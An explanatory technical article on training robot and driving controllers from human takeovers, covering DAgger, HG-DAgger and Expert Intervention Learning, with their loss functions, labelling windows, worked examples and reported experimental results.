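# Expert intervention learning and intervention-weighted regression

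## Why takeovers are used to train controllers

Expert Intervention Learning and intervention-weighted regression are two ways of training the software that drives a car or moves a robot arm. In both, a human operator watches the software, takes control when it is about to fail and hands control back once the danger has passed. Both methods use recordings of these episodes as training data. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical case, in which a learned controller drives a rally car around a track while the operator monitors it, much as a driver monitors cruise control. When the car starts to skid off the track, the operator takes over, recovers the car and hands control back.

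The learner is the controller being trained, and the operator is the human who supervises it (many papers write "expert"). A takeover is the moment when the operator takes control. An intervention is the period that follows, until the operator hands control back.

A controller can learn from a human without takeovers if the operator drives the track many times while a computer logs everything, and the controller then learns to copy the recorded driving. Engineers tried this first, and takeovers are best understood as a response to the problems they had with it.

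### Copying the operator

At each time step the machine is in a state s and the learner chooses an action a. For instance, *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) trained a test car whose learner received the car's speed, heading and position on the road, plus the distances to the lane edges and to the nearest obstacle in each lane. The learner's action was a steering angle and a speed. A policy π is a rule that maps states to actions, and π_θ is a policy with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The state distribution d_π describes how often a policy π visits each state, averaged over the T steps of a task. The operator's policy, π_E, has its own state distribution.

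Behavioural cloning collects a dataset D of state-action pairs while the operator does the task, then fits the learner to it by supervised learning. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, write the objective as a squared error. Choose the θ that minimises

the average over (s, a) in D of ‖π_θ(s) − a‖²,

that is, the squared distance between the learner's action and the operator's. The method is old and it can work. ALVINN, a shallow neural network, followed lanes on public roads this way, as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) recounts. Its designer, Dean Pomerleau, already knew the catch. In a passage that *ADAPS* (2019) quotes, he warned that demonstrations of good driving are not enough: the network also has to see how a car gets back to the middle of the road after an error.

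But D contains only states the operator reached, so an operator who keeps to the middle of the road never shows what to do at its edge. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets when it acts alone is called covariate shift. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes this problem in a small drone that had to fly through a forest. The pilot steered around trees early, so most of the demonstrations showed straight flight with trees off to the side. A cloned controller makes small errors and ends up heading straight for a tree, closer than the pilot ever came. The data contain no example of the hard turn it then needs.

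The learner's own actions can make this worse by feeding back into its inputs. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car learning to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, the previous action predicts the current one almost all the time, so the learner comes to rely on the previous action. If the car then brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking.

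Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard account of how fast the damage grows. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of running π for T steps. Suppose the clone disagrees with the operator in a fraction ε of the states that the operator visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε.

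One factor of T counts the steps at which a first mistake can happen. The other counts the steps after it, all of which may go wrong because the learner is now somewhere it has no data for. Suppose instead that the learner achieves the error rate ε on the states it visits itself. The bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε,

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the operator does everything from then on. Take a task of 600 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand, and u = 1. The quadratic bound allows 360 units of extra cost and the linear bound 0.6.

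Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that quadratic growth is not inevitable. Cloning with a logarithmic loss already achieves linear growth if the learner's policy class contains the operator's policy, and that policy is deterministic and does not change over time. Under these conditions, querying the operator online brings no further gain in general. That would remove much of the reason for having an operator correct the learner as it runs.

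However, the result is of limited use for physical machines, because it requires the learner to match the operator in a particular statistical distance. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that deterministic policies cannot do this when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. In the paper's examples, a smooth deterministic clone's execution error grows exponentially with T, even though the system damps small disturbances by itself. Predicting several actions at once ("action chunking") and sampling actions from a diffusion model, both common in current robot learning, can avoid this problem, as can demonstrations that are spread widely enough.

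Human operators are also noisy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, proved that a learner copying recordings of an expert who sometimes errs may need a number of recordings exponential in the length of the task to match an error-free version of that expert. A learner that can query the same noisy expert in the states it visits itself needs only polynomially many rounds. Their experiments used language models and modular arithmetic, so applying the result to robots is an inference, but robotics normally involves continuous actions and noisy demonstrators. The case for teaching the learner in its own states still seems to hold after the revisions.

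### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the algorithm with which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell did this. It runs in rounds:

1. The operator performs the task, and the learner fits a first policy to the recording.
2. The learner runs its current policy, mistakes included, while the system logs every state it reaches.
3. The operator labels each of those states with the action he or she would have taken there.
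4. The new pairs join all the pairs from earlier rounds.
5. The learner fits a new policy to the whole collection and returns to step 2.

At the end, the engineer keeps the policy that did best on validation data. Optionally, at each time step during step 2, the machine executes the operator's action with probability β and the learner's action otherwise, with β shrinking from round to round.

One of the 2010 experiments used a racing game, Super Tux Kart, in which a linear controller had to keep a kart on a track floating in space. Each round added one lap, about 1,000 labelled images. Cloning did not improve with more human laps because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

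The guarantee behind this comes from a no-regret argument in online learning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee holds only if the learner can achieve a low loss on the states it visits, and that it does not ensure good performance from a finite amount of data.

### Labels from people who are not in control

Step 3 of DAgger is hard on people. Mandlekar and colleagues calculate that a 30-second robot arm task, controlled at 20 Hz, produces 600 states to label for every trajectory. Ten trajectories produce 6,000. In a steering game each label is one joystick value, but the arm moves in six dimensions, and the operator has to estimate the right motion in each of them without moving anything. Much of this labeling is also wasted, because an early learner wanders into states that no competent controller would visit.

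The labels also tend to be bad. In the forest flights of 2012, the drone followed the learner's commands while the pilot worked a joystick whose commands the system recorded but did not execute. The pilot could easily judge whether to turn left or right but not how much, because the joystick had no visible effect, and often turned too far. Reaction time also delayed the labels whenever the drone did something unexpected. To compensate, Ross and colleagues drew a line on the camera image to show roughly where the pilot's command would have taken the drone, and let the pilot label a replay at a third of real speed.

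*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) measured the effect in a pilot study. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster, each starting with 20 demonstrations by remote control. One condition added 40 more demonstrations, and the other added 40 robot trajectories that the students labelled afterwards from half-speed video. Policies trained only on remote control succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those trained with the retroactive labels. Five of the students then tried to reproduce their own remote-control commands through the labelling interface. The two sets of commands correlated at 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation, so people could not reliably say what they would do. Bad labels may not explain the whole gap, since the robot's own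 trajectories also contained recovery motions that are harder to learn.

DAgger shares control with the operator by flipping a weighted coin at each step to decide whether the human or the machine steers. The human experiences this switching as lag in the steering. Kelly and colleagues compare the effect to pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's successive overcorrections destabilise an aircraft. In their driving simulations, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the operator's share of control shrank. They suspect that the labels had deteriorated, but they did not test this directly.

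Letting the operator take over completely deals with most of these problems. The operator's actions now move the machine, so the operator sees what each one does and can adjust the next. The operator has sole control until handing it back. Labelling takes no extra work, because the recording of a three-second intervention at 20 Hz already contains 60 state-action pairs. Those pairs start from states the learner reached on its own, which are the states DAgger was designed to cover. HG-DAgger, the "human-gated" variant of DAgger, uses this approach. By 2026 such takeovers are standard practice, and *TILDE* (2026), a paper on training robot arms that follow spoken or written instructions, treats them as the representative form of DAgger with a human in the loop.

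One drawback of takeovers is that the supervisor has to watch the robot continuously, which *TimelyDAgger* (2026) points out in arguing for robots that request help themselves. Another is that the operator no longer labels every state, as DAgger's guarantee requires.

### Errors that cannot be undone

When a kart falls off the track in Super Tux Kart, the game puts it back in the middle, but a real car has no such reset. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reserve the word "catastrophe" for errors that cannot be made up for later, such as a self-driving car's crash. Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that every error is recoverable, and in effect try everything. The paper's simplest counterexample has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner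 without further information can tell them apart only by trying one, and it cannot undo that choice.

Irreversibility also weakens the argument for DAgger. The constant u in the linear bound measures how much one wrong action worsens the total result when the operator does everything right afterwards. If the car has gone over the cliff, perfect driving can't recover anything, so u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. Step 2 also puts the learner in control of the machine when the learner performs worst.

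So somebody has to stop the error before it happens. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm either queries a mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is sufficiently learnable, the rate of queries can fall towards zero over time. The learner decides when to ask in their model. Letting the human decide when to take over helps when the learner does not recognise the danger, but only if the human can recognise it and react in time. Kelly and colleagues rule out their method for domains where people cannot do this.

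On the forest drone, DAgger used takeovers only for safety. The pilot could take control or force an emergency landing to prevent a crash, so the data covered only states in which the drone was still reasonably safe. Ross and colleagues argue that DAgger's guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within those states.

### What a takeover leaves in the record

The log of a supervised run includes the states and the operator's actions during each intervention. These actions are explicit feedback, and a learner can copy them just as it copies demonstrations.

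A recording of expert interventions contains the time of each takeover as well as the expert's corrections. When a rally driver grabs the wheel from a learner near the edge of the track, the driver shows how to get back, and the timing shows that the last second or so of the learner's driving was going wrong. *OopsieRecover* (2026) corrects vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot motions. It uses the takeover time to locate the situation that prompted the correction, and the human-controlled segment as a preferred continuation from there.

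For the rest of the log, often most of it, the operator watched and did nothing. Spencer and colleagues treat this as evidence too, because if the operator could have stepped in and did not, the learner's behaviour was presumably good enough, even where the operator would have driven differently. The presence, absence and timing of takeovers give implicit feedback on the learner's behaviour. This feedback takes no extra effort from the operator, but it is harder to interpret than a steering command. An operator who lets the car run wide through a bend may be content with its path or may not have reacted yet, and the log at that moment is the same in both cases.

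## Learning only from the operator's recoveries

In HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues avoid having to interpret the operator's inaction by training the learner only on the operator's actions and leaving out the steps at which the learner was in control. *BlenDAgger* (2026) lists later versions that sample the training data differently, learn a separate correction to the original policy, or let the operator push against a compliant robot. The original HG-DAgger remains a common baseline.

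### The permitted set and the gating rule

Kelly and colleagues assume that the operator has in mind a set of states in which it is safe to let the learner drive. They call it the permitted set, P. The operator reveals P only by taking over when the car leaves it and handing back control once the car is inside again.

A gating rule decides at each step who is in control. In HG-DAgger it is

g(s) = 1 if s is outside P, and 0 if s is inside P.

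The method is "human-gated" because the operator applies this rule. In robot-gated methods, the machine decides when to call for help. During round i, the car follows a mixed policy

π_i(s) = g(s) π_E(s) + (1 − g(s)) π_θ(o),

where π_E is the operator's policy and π_θ is the learner's current one. Since g is always 0 or 1, one of the two terms is always zero, so the operator has either full control or none.

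The learner's policy depends on an observation o instead of the full state s, because the operator usually knows more than the learner. On the test car, the learner received seven numbers, while the driver could look at the whole road.

The rule for collecting data follows from the gate. Round i contributes the pairs

D_i = {(o, π_E(s)) : g(s) = 1},

that is, what the learner would have observed at each operator-controlled step, paired with what the operator did.

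Training starts with behavioural cloning on full demonstrations, so the operator never has to correct an untrained learner. Each later round includes several supervised drives, and the data is pooled across rounds as in DAgger. The demonstrations are meant to teach the learner the normal path, while the interventions show it how to get back to that path.

### A record of 100 steps

In a drive of 100 steps, for example, the learner starts well, but from step 46 the car drifts towards the edge of the road. The operator takes over at step 61, steers back to the middle of the lane, and hands back control after step 80. The learner drives the last 20 steps without trouble.

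| Steps | In control | What happens | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–45 | learner | ordinary driving | discards |
| 46–60 | learner | drift towards the edge | discards |
| 61–80 | operator | recovery | keeps |
| 81–100 | learner | ordinary driving | discards |

HG-DAgger keeps 20 of the 100 steps. At this rate, an operator has to supervise 10,000 steps to produce 2,000 labels.

This method discards the learner's steps because copying them would reinforce what the learner already does, including the drift. Keeping only the good steps would require knowing that the trouble began at step 46, but the log records only the takeover at step 61. But discarding them all gives the learner no training signal against the actions in steps 46 to 60, so it learns only how to recover from them.

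*RaC* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) follows the same rule, except that it also adds the learner's entire run to the dataset when the learner completes a whole task without help. The example record would still contribute 20 steps.

### Doubt as a measure of risk

HG-DAgger has a by-product, which is an estimate of where the finished learner is likely to fail. The learner is an ensemble, meaning several neural networks that each propose an action. The networks tend to agree on situations that are common in the training data and to disagree on unfamiliar ones. Let C be the covariance matrix of their outputs for an observation o. Its diagonal holds the variance of the proposed steering angles and the variance of the proposed speeds. The learner's doubt is the length of that diagonal:

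d(o) = ‖diag(C)‖₂.

The idea comes from *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), which lets the learner act only if its variance is below one threshold and its action is within another threshold of the expert's. An engineer has to choose both thresholds. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still describes the variance threshold as hard to set in advance.

Kelly and colleagues learn the threshold from the takeovers. Each time the operator takes control, the system logs the learner's doubt at that moment. The example record adds one entry, from step 61. After the last round, the threshold τ is the mean of the final quarter of the log, which would be the last ten entries if there were 40 takeovers. The mean excludes earlier entries because they come from poorly trained learners that no longer resemble the final one, but an average over very few takeovers would be unreliable.

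The estimated permitted set consists of all states in which the doubt is at most τ. It doesn't affect training or who drives. Kelly and colleagues used it to judge the finished policy, and proposed that a car could later use it to decide when to switch to a more cautious controller. That would need some care because τ is an average over takeovers, some of which will normally have happened at a lower doubt, in states that the threshold counts as safe.

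They tested the threshold by starting the simulated car in states inside and outside the estimated set. They drew all starts from the same moderate range of positions, headings and speeds, so that the outside group would not consist of states the car could not recover from.

| Start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Mean length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside the threshold | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.63 s |
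| outside the threshold | 7.533 | 12.092 | 3.74 s |

Collisions were 12 times as frequent outside the threshold as inside it, and road departures 20 times as frequent. In another test, Kelly and colleagues checked point by point on 40 random obstacle layouts whether the threshold separated free road from obstacles and roadside. The learned τ was close to the best possible value, and a moderately higher value marked dangerous areas as safe. Free road is only a proxy for safety, because a car on it may already be unable to avoid a crash.

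Doubt measures how unfamiliar a situation is, which doesn't always match how dangerous it is. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives two examples from the MetaDrive driving simulator, with doubt measured by ensemble variance against a fixed threshold. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the variance stayed low although the human saw a need to intervene. Later in training, the variance rose above the threshold on a curve that the learner handled well. These are two illustrations from a paper that proposes a competing method, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

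### The driving experiments

The task was to weave through stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road. The cars stood about 30 metres apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. Kelly and colleagues first cloned a policy from 10,000 labelled steps of human driving. They then compared more cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger as ways to improve it, giving each method five rounds of 2,000 further labels. The last HG-DAgger round produced fewer labels because the learner rarely needed help by then.

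In simulated tests of every intermediate policy on the same eight obstacle layouts, collision and departure rates fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with either alternative.

The comparison is by number of labels, which favors HG-DAgger. In DAgger the operator labels every step, so 2,000 labels take 2,000 steps of driving, but an HG-DAgger operator also has to watch the steps that produce no labels. Plotting the results against supervision time would be more useful to someone who pays the operator by the hour, and it might show a smaller advantage for HG-DAgger.

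The team also trained and tested policies on a real car, an MG-GS, with obstacles that existed only in simulation. A safety driver monitored the car throughout. A second driver, who could see the simulated obstacles, took control by turning an auxiliary steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. Each method's final policy drove five fixed layouts.

| Method | Collisions | Collisions per km | Road departures | Road departures per km |
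|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 0.973 | 6 | 5.837 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1.020 | 1 | 1.020 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rates imply that the cloned policy and the DAgger policy each drove only about a kilometre. HG-DAgger had one fewer collision and one fewer departure than DAgger, and Kelly and colleagues treat this result as a reason for further tests, not as statistical evidence. HG-DAgger's distribution of steering angles was also 21.1% closer to the human driver's than DAgger's was.

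### Many recoveries and little ordinary driving

By the end of these experiments, the HG-DAgger dataset held 10,000 steps of full demonstrations and almost as many steps from interventions. Nearly half the data therefore came from moments when the operator thought the car was in trouble, although a good learner spends most of its time in ordinary driving. Training minimises the average error over the dataset, so a learner that cannot fit everything may end up more accurate on recoveries but less accurate on ordinary driving.

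The learner's only examples of ordinary driving come from the initial demonstrations, which follow the path the operator chose. Suppose the learner habitually drives half a metre to the left of that path. The operator considers this safe and never intervenes, so that driving is never labelled. The logs contain plenty of it, such as steps 1 to 45 and 81 to 100 of the example, but HG-DAgger does not use it. Spencer and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which the method fails.

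How much a learner loses by training only on the operator's recoveries seems to depend heavily on the task. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) had human operators train learners in two driving simulators. In MetaDrive, the HG-DAgger learner reached its destination in only 4.5% of test drives, no better than a behavioural clone's 7.3%. Intervention-weighted regression, which also trains on the learner's own steps, reached 46.5%. The gap was much smaller in CARLA, where HG-DAgger reached 47% and intervention-weighted regression 60%, and HG-DAgger clearly beat the clone's 20%. Peng and colleagues partly blame the discarded data. When they removed the learner's unassisted steps from their own reinforcement learning method, its success in CARLA fell from 73% to 33%.

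The MetaDrive figure is uncertain, though, because Peng and colleagues could repeat the human-operator experiments only a few times and report no spread for HG-DAgger.

Results are better for robot arms that start from a large pretrained policy. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, ran HG-DAgger on groups of two-armed robots that folded clothes, packed phones and did three other tasks. In 120 trials per task on robots that had supplied no training data, average success rose from 36.3% after ordinary demonstrations to 81.0% after HG-DAgger. The learner predicted one second of motion at a time, and only seconds entirely under human control counted as training examples. An intervention shorter than a second therefore contributes nothing unless it lasts until the end of the episode.

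Even so, on the three harder tasks, training with a single robot could make the learner worse. Yu and colleagues suspect that the learner overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

*Scalable Behavior Cloning* gives a concrete case of how a dataset of interventions can mislead a learner. 

In the box-folding experiment of *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), the earlier demonstrations took place inside a cage and the interventions outside it. A learner trained only on the new interventions could use the missing cage as a cue for how to act, and its performance got worse. A mixture of 80% earlier data, 10% interventions and 10% other steps from the same new episodes worked better. That mixture also beat training on whole episodes, so emphasizing the interventions still helped.

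### What the interventions contain

When a driver intervenes, the car usually returns to a normal position on the road, but this kind of recovery is less common with robot arms. Hu and colleagues found that operators who intervened without special instructions mostly pushed the task forward from wherever the robot had got stuck, and seldom returned it to a familiar position first. They therefore told operators to return the robot to a familiar position, then move the task forward, and then end the episode. Policies trained this way consistently outperformed HG-DAgger. They hung a shirt successfully 78.3% of the time after training on five hours of data.

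Interventions also pass on the operator's habits. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of HG-DAgger on a simulated task in which a robot screws a leg into a table top. Their scripted expert imitated human habits such as pausing and realigning the leg several times. The corrections mostly fixed basic errors like missed insertions, but the learner still got stuck realigning the leg endlessly. It received only the two latest observations, so it could not tell how long it had been aligning the leg. The expert could tell, and its corrections contained the same pauses and repetitions. More corrections of this kind cannot solve the problem, because the learner would still see only two observations at a time.

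### Operators who cannot react in time

The gating rule assumes that the operator takes over as soon as the state leaves P. If the operator in the example reacts at step 70 instead of step 61, the car is closer to the edge, and the system records a harder recovery or a crash rather than the easier correction that was possible nine steps earlier. The system also logs the doubt at step 70. If doubt grows as the car drifts, late takeovers raise τ, and the estimated permitted set then includes states that the operator would consider unsafe.

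The first moments of an intervention can also be poor examples. Yu and colleagues drop the first few steps after each takeover because operators may then hesitate or move the controls abruptly. This helps with clumsy starts but cannot fix a correction that came too late. Kelly and colleagues therefore limit their method to operators who can spot danger and react quickly.

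## How Expert Intervention Learning reads the timing of a takeover

HG-DAgger keeps only 20 steps of the 100-step record. Expert Intervention Learning copies the same 20 steps, but it also uses the time of the takeover to label the learner's own driving as acceptable or unacceptable. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues first described the method in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). Their 2021 article adds an experiment but leaves the model, the labels and the losses unchanged.

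### The good-enough region

A learner that has to act optimally everywhere needs the operator's advice everywhere. If it only has to avoid being interrupted, it can get by with knowing what the operator tolerates. Spencer and colleagues make three assumptions about this:

1. The operator considers a certain set of state-action pairs, G, good enough.
2. While the learner stays in G, the operator does not intervene, even if he or she would have acted differently.
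3. As soon as the learner leaves G, the operator takes over and steers the system back into it.

G resembles HG-DAgger's permitted set P, but P contains only states, while G contains pairs of states and actions. Under G, a car half a metre from the edge of the road can be acceptable if it is turning back towards the middle and unacceptable if it is turning outwards.

The third assumption is strong. A reviewer of the conference paper by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues expected it to fail with real people because they are inconsistent and their idea of "good enough" changes over time. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) later found in *Q-OIL* that eight people supervising a simulated robot tended to take over when its progress had stalled for a while, a pattern that a fixed set of single state-action pairs cannot express.

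If the assumptions hold, there is still the problem that the log mixes two drivers. Spencer and colleagues separate them by treating the state at the takeover as the end of the learner's episode. The distribution d_π then covers only the states that the learner reaches before a takeover, and a second distribution, d_π^I, covers the states that the operator passes through afterwards. The objective is to choose the policy π that minimises

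Pr[(s, π(s)) is outside G] + λ · Pr[π(s) ≠ π_E(s)],

with s drawn from d_π in the first term and from d_π^I in the second. The first term is the share of time that the learner spends outside the good-enough region. The second is how often it would choose a different action from the operator's during an intervention, and λ is the weight of this second term.

The objective does not require the learner to resemble the operator inside G, so a habit such as driving half a metre to the left incurs no penalty as long as the operator tolerates it.

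### Cutting the record

G exists only in the operator's head, so the algorithm has to guess its boundary from the takeover times. An episode consists of the learner's stretch of driving and the intervention that follows, if there is one. Two fractions, α_L and α_E, determine the labels:

- **Good-enough steps** are the learner's stretch without its last fraction α_L.
- **Bad steps** are the last fraction α_L of the learner's stretch and, optionally, the first fraction α_E of the operator's.
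- **Intervention steps** are the operator's whole stretch.

In the example record, the learner drives for 60 steps before the takeover, so a pre-intervention window of 15 steps gives α_L = 15/60 = 0.25. If α_E is zero, the labels are as follows.

| Steps | In control | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–45 | learner | good enough |
| 46–60 | learner | bad |
| 61–80 | operator | intervention, to be copied |
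| 81–100 | learner | good enough |

The last 20 steps form a new episode because the takeover ended the first one. No takeover follows them, so none are bad. All 100 steps now contribute to training.

The sets can overlap. With α_E = 0.1, steps 61 and 62 each count as bad and as steps to copy. This makes sense if the operator is already taking the best possible action in a state the learner should never have reached.

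Labelling steps 46 to 60 as bad seems to conflict with the third assumption. If the operator takes over as soon as the learner leaves G, the steps before that moment must have been inside G. They can still deserve a bad label if they led the learner out of G, or if the operator reacted late. Only the first reason can apply in the simulations of Spencer and colleagues, because a program played the operator and took over exactly when the learner's action exceeded a cost threshold. Nearly all the steps in the window were acceptable by that threshold, so the bad label is better understood as "leads to a takeover soon" than as "outside G".

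### A cost score with a threshold

The learner itself is a cost score, Q_θ(s,a), which assigns a number to each possible action in a state. Lower is better, and the policy picks the action with the lowest score:

π_θ(s) = the action a that minimises Q_θ(s,a).

Reinforcement learning uses the letter Q for the action value, which estimates the total future return of an action and has to be consistent from one step to the next. The cost score does not have to be consistent in this way because the operator never specifies a reward. It only has to satisfy the constraints that follow from the labels. B is a threshold that separates acceptable from unacceptable scores.

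| Label | Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| good enough | Q_θ(s,a) ≤ B | max(0, Q_θ(s,a) − B) |
| bad | Q_θ(s,a) > B | max(0, B − Q_θ(s,a)) |
| intervention | Q_θ(s,a) < Q_θ(s,a′) for every other action a′ | sum over a′ of max(0, Q_θ(s,a) − Q_θ(s,a′)) |

The value of B is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to B and every score changes nothing. Spencer and colleagues set B to zero.

The losses in the last column replace a simple count of violated constraints. A small change in θ usually leaves that count unchanged, so the count gives an optimiser no direction in which to adjust θ. These "hinge" losses are zero when the score satisfies the constraint and otherwise grow in proportion to the violation. They are also convex in θ if the score is a weighted sum of features with θ as the weights.

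The first two losses together are the bounds loss, ℓ_B, which uses implicit feedback. The third is the copying loss, ℓ_C, which uses the operator's actions. Training minimises ℓ_B + λℓ_C.

The constraints use the score in two ways, which *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes for scores of this type in general. Making a decision only requires the right answer to have a lower score than the others. To detect something, such as a face in an image, one compares a single score with a threshold. Expert Intervention Learning trains one function to do both.

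The learner does not need the threshold B while driving, because it always picks the lowest-scoring action. If any available action scores at or below B, the lowest-scoring one does too, so the policy stays in the estimated good-enough region whenever it can. If every action scores above B, the policy picks the least bad one, and the copying loss is meant to make this the operator's recovery. A step can therefore satisfy both the "bad" and "intervention" constraints when the operator's action has the lowest score but that score is still above B.

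### One loss worked by hand

Suppose the car has three actions (left, straight and right), with B = 0 and λ = 1. This example uses one step with each label from the example record and made-up scores for a half-trained learner.

| Step | Label | Action taken | Scores | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | good enough | straight | straight 0.4 | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 |
| 55 | bad | straight | straight −0.5 | 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 |
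| 61 | intervention | left | left 0.3, straight −0.2, right 0.6 | (0.3 + 0.2) + 0 = 0.5 |

At step 61 the operator's action, left, should have the lowest score. Its score is already lower than the score for right, so that comparison adds nothing to the loss, but it is 0.5 higher than the score for straight. If this learner were in control, it would drive straight on towards the edge. The total loss is 0.4 + 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.4.

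To reduce it, training has to lower the score of going straight at step 30 and raise the score of the same action at step 55. It can do both only by using a difference between the two situations. In the experiments of Spencer and colleagues, the score was a weighted sum of five features of the path the car was about to take: whether it crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, its distance from the nearest obstacle, its distance from a reference path, and a constant. Going straight takes the car further from the reference path at step 55 than at step 30, so a higher weight on that distance raises the score more at step 55. The new weight also applies in places where the operator never intervened.

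However, all three losses are zero if every action in every state scores exactly B, even though this violates the strict constraints for bad and intervention steps and gives the policy no basis for choosing an action. When B = 0 and the score is a weighted sum of features, setting all weights to zero has this effect. Halving every weight in this case halves the loss, so if no set of weights satisfies all the constraints, the exact minimum is the useless all-zero solution.

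LeCun (2006) describes the same weakness in the perceptron loss, a close relative of the copying loss. The perceptron loss has no margin, so it does not rule out an almost flat score, but it works well in practice, particularly with models that cannot represent a flat score. A weighted sum can represent a flat score. An engineer could fix this by requiring good steps to score some distance below B and bad steps some distance above it, with a similar gap between the operator's action and the others.

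### The training loop

The algorithm repeats the same few operations over N rounds:

1. Start with three empty sets, one per label, and any policy.
2. Run the current learner until the operator takes over or the episode ends, and record any intervention.
3. Cut the new episode as above and add its steps to the three sets.
4. Find the θ that minimises ℓ_B + λℓ_C on everything collected so far, and return to step 2 with the new learner.

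After the last round, the engineer picks the best θ on validation data, as in DAgger.

The learner has to drive again after every update because a new θ also changes which states the car reaches. Fitting all past rounds at once is called follow-the-leader because it chooses the parameters that would have done best so far. A learner can instead take a small gradient step after each time step, which avoids storing the data. Spencer and colleagues trained in batches to make their experiments easier to repeat.

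The weight λ decides how much the operator's actions count relative to the timing of takeovers. With λ = 0, the learner ignores how the operator recovered and learns only which of its own steps were acceptable. An emergency stop button would supply enough information for that. With a very large λ, the bounds loss has almost no influence and the method becomes HG-DAgger, with a choice among fixed actions in place of regression. Spencer and colleagues used λ = 1 and warn that either extreme slows learning by wasting half the feedback. (In the appendix to their 2021 article, λ multiplies the bounds loss, so large and small values trade places.)

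The effect of λ = 1 also depends on how the losses are combined. Spencer and colleagues first write the objective as a sum over all labelled steps, and later as separate averages over the learner's steps and the operator's. Suppose the data contain 1,000 learner steps and 20 operator steps, which is likely once the learner drives well. A plain sum then has 50 bounds terms for every operator step. With separate averages, λ sets the relative weight of the two kinds of feedback, however rare takeovers become.

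### How long the window should be

The 15-step window comes from the way the test car planned. The one-tenth-scale car had a library of 64 short manoeuvres, each covering the next 15 steps, or about three metres. At every step, the controller scored all 64, chose the one with the lowest score, and carried out only its first steering and acceleration command. An action a is therefore a whole planned manoeuvre.

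When this car arrives in a bad state, it has usually been planning a path through that state for up to 15 steps, and the choices made during those steps are the ones to discourage. Spencer and colleagues therefore set the window to the planning horizon. Reaction time mattered less because it was usually much shorter. They set α_E to zero because a skilled operator returned the car to G quickly. They note, however, that a positive value can teach the learner to avoid the jerky first moments of a recovery.

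Because the window has a fixed length, α_L varies between episodes. With a 15-step window, half of the learner's steps count as bad if the operator takes over after 30 steps, and all of them do if the operator takes over at step 10.

In the example, the drift happens to begin exactly 15 steps before the takeover. Other windows would mislabel part of the record.

| Window | α_L | Good enough | Bad | Mislabelled |
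|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.08 | 1–55 | 56–60 | 10 steps of drift, as good |
| 15 steps | 0.25 | 1–45 | 46–60 | none |
| 30 steps | 0.50 | 1–30 | 31–60 | 15 steps of ordinary driving, as bad |

A window that is too short is probably more harmful than one that is too long. A long window marks some ordinary driving as bad, but similar driving will count as good in many other episodes, and those labels can outweigh the wrong ones. If the window is always too short, the early part of every drift counts as good, and no other data correct this.

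Spencer and colleagues write that a poorly chosen window makes performance decline smoothly towards that of HG-DAgger. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, had less success when they reimplemented the method for operators who often reacted late. Treating every step outside a 5-step window as good worked poorly, as did treating every step inside a 30-step window as bad, so they labelled only steps outside the 30-step window as good. The method still did much worse than HG-DAgger in one of their driving tasks, so the decline is not always gentle.

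A reviewer of the 2020 paper asked whether the window could adapt to the operator's habits. Spencer and colleagues suggested that a Bayesian method could infer the window, but they did not build one. *MILE* (2025) criticizes such methods more broadly for having no model of why the operator chooses not to intervene.

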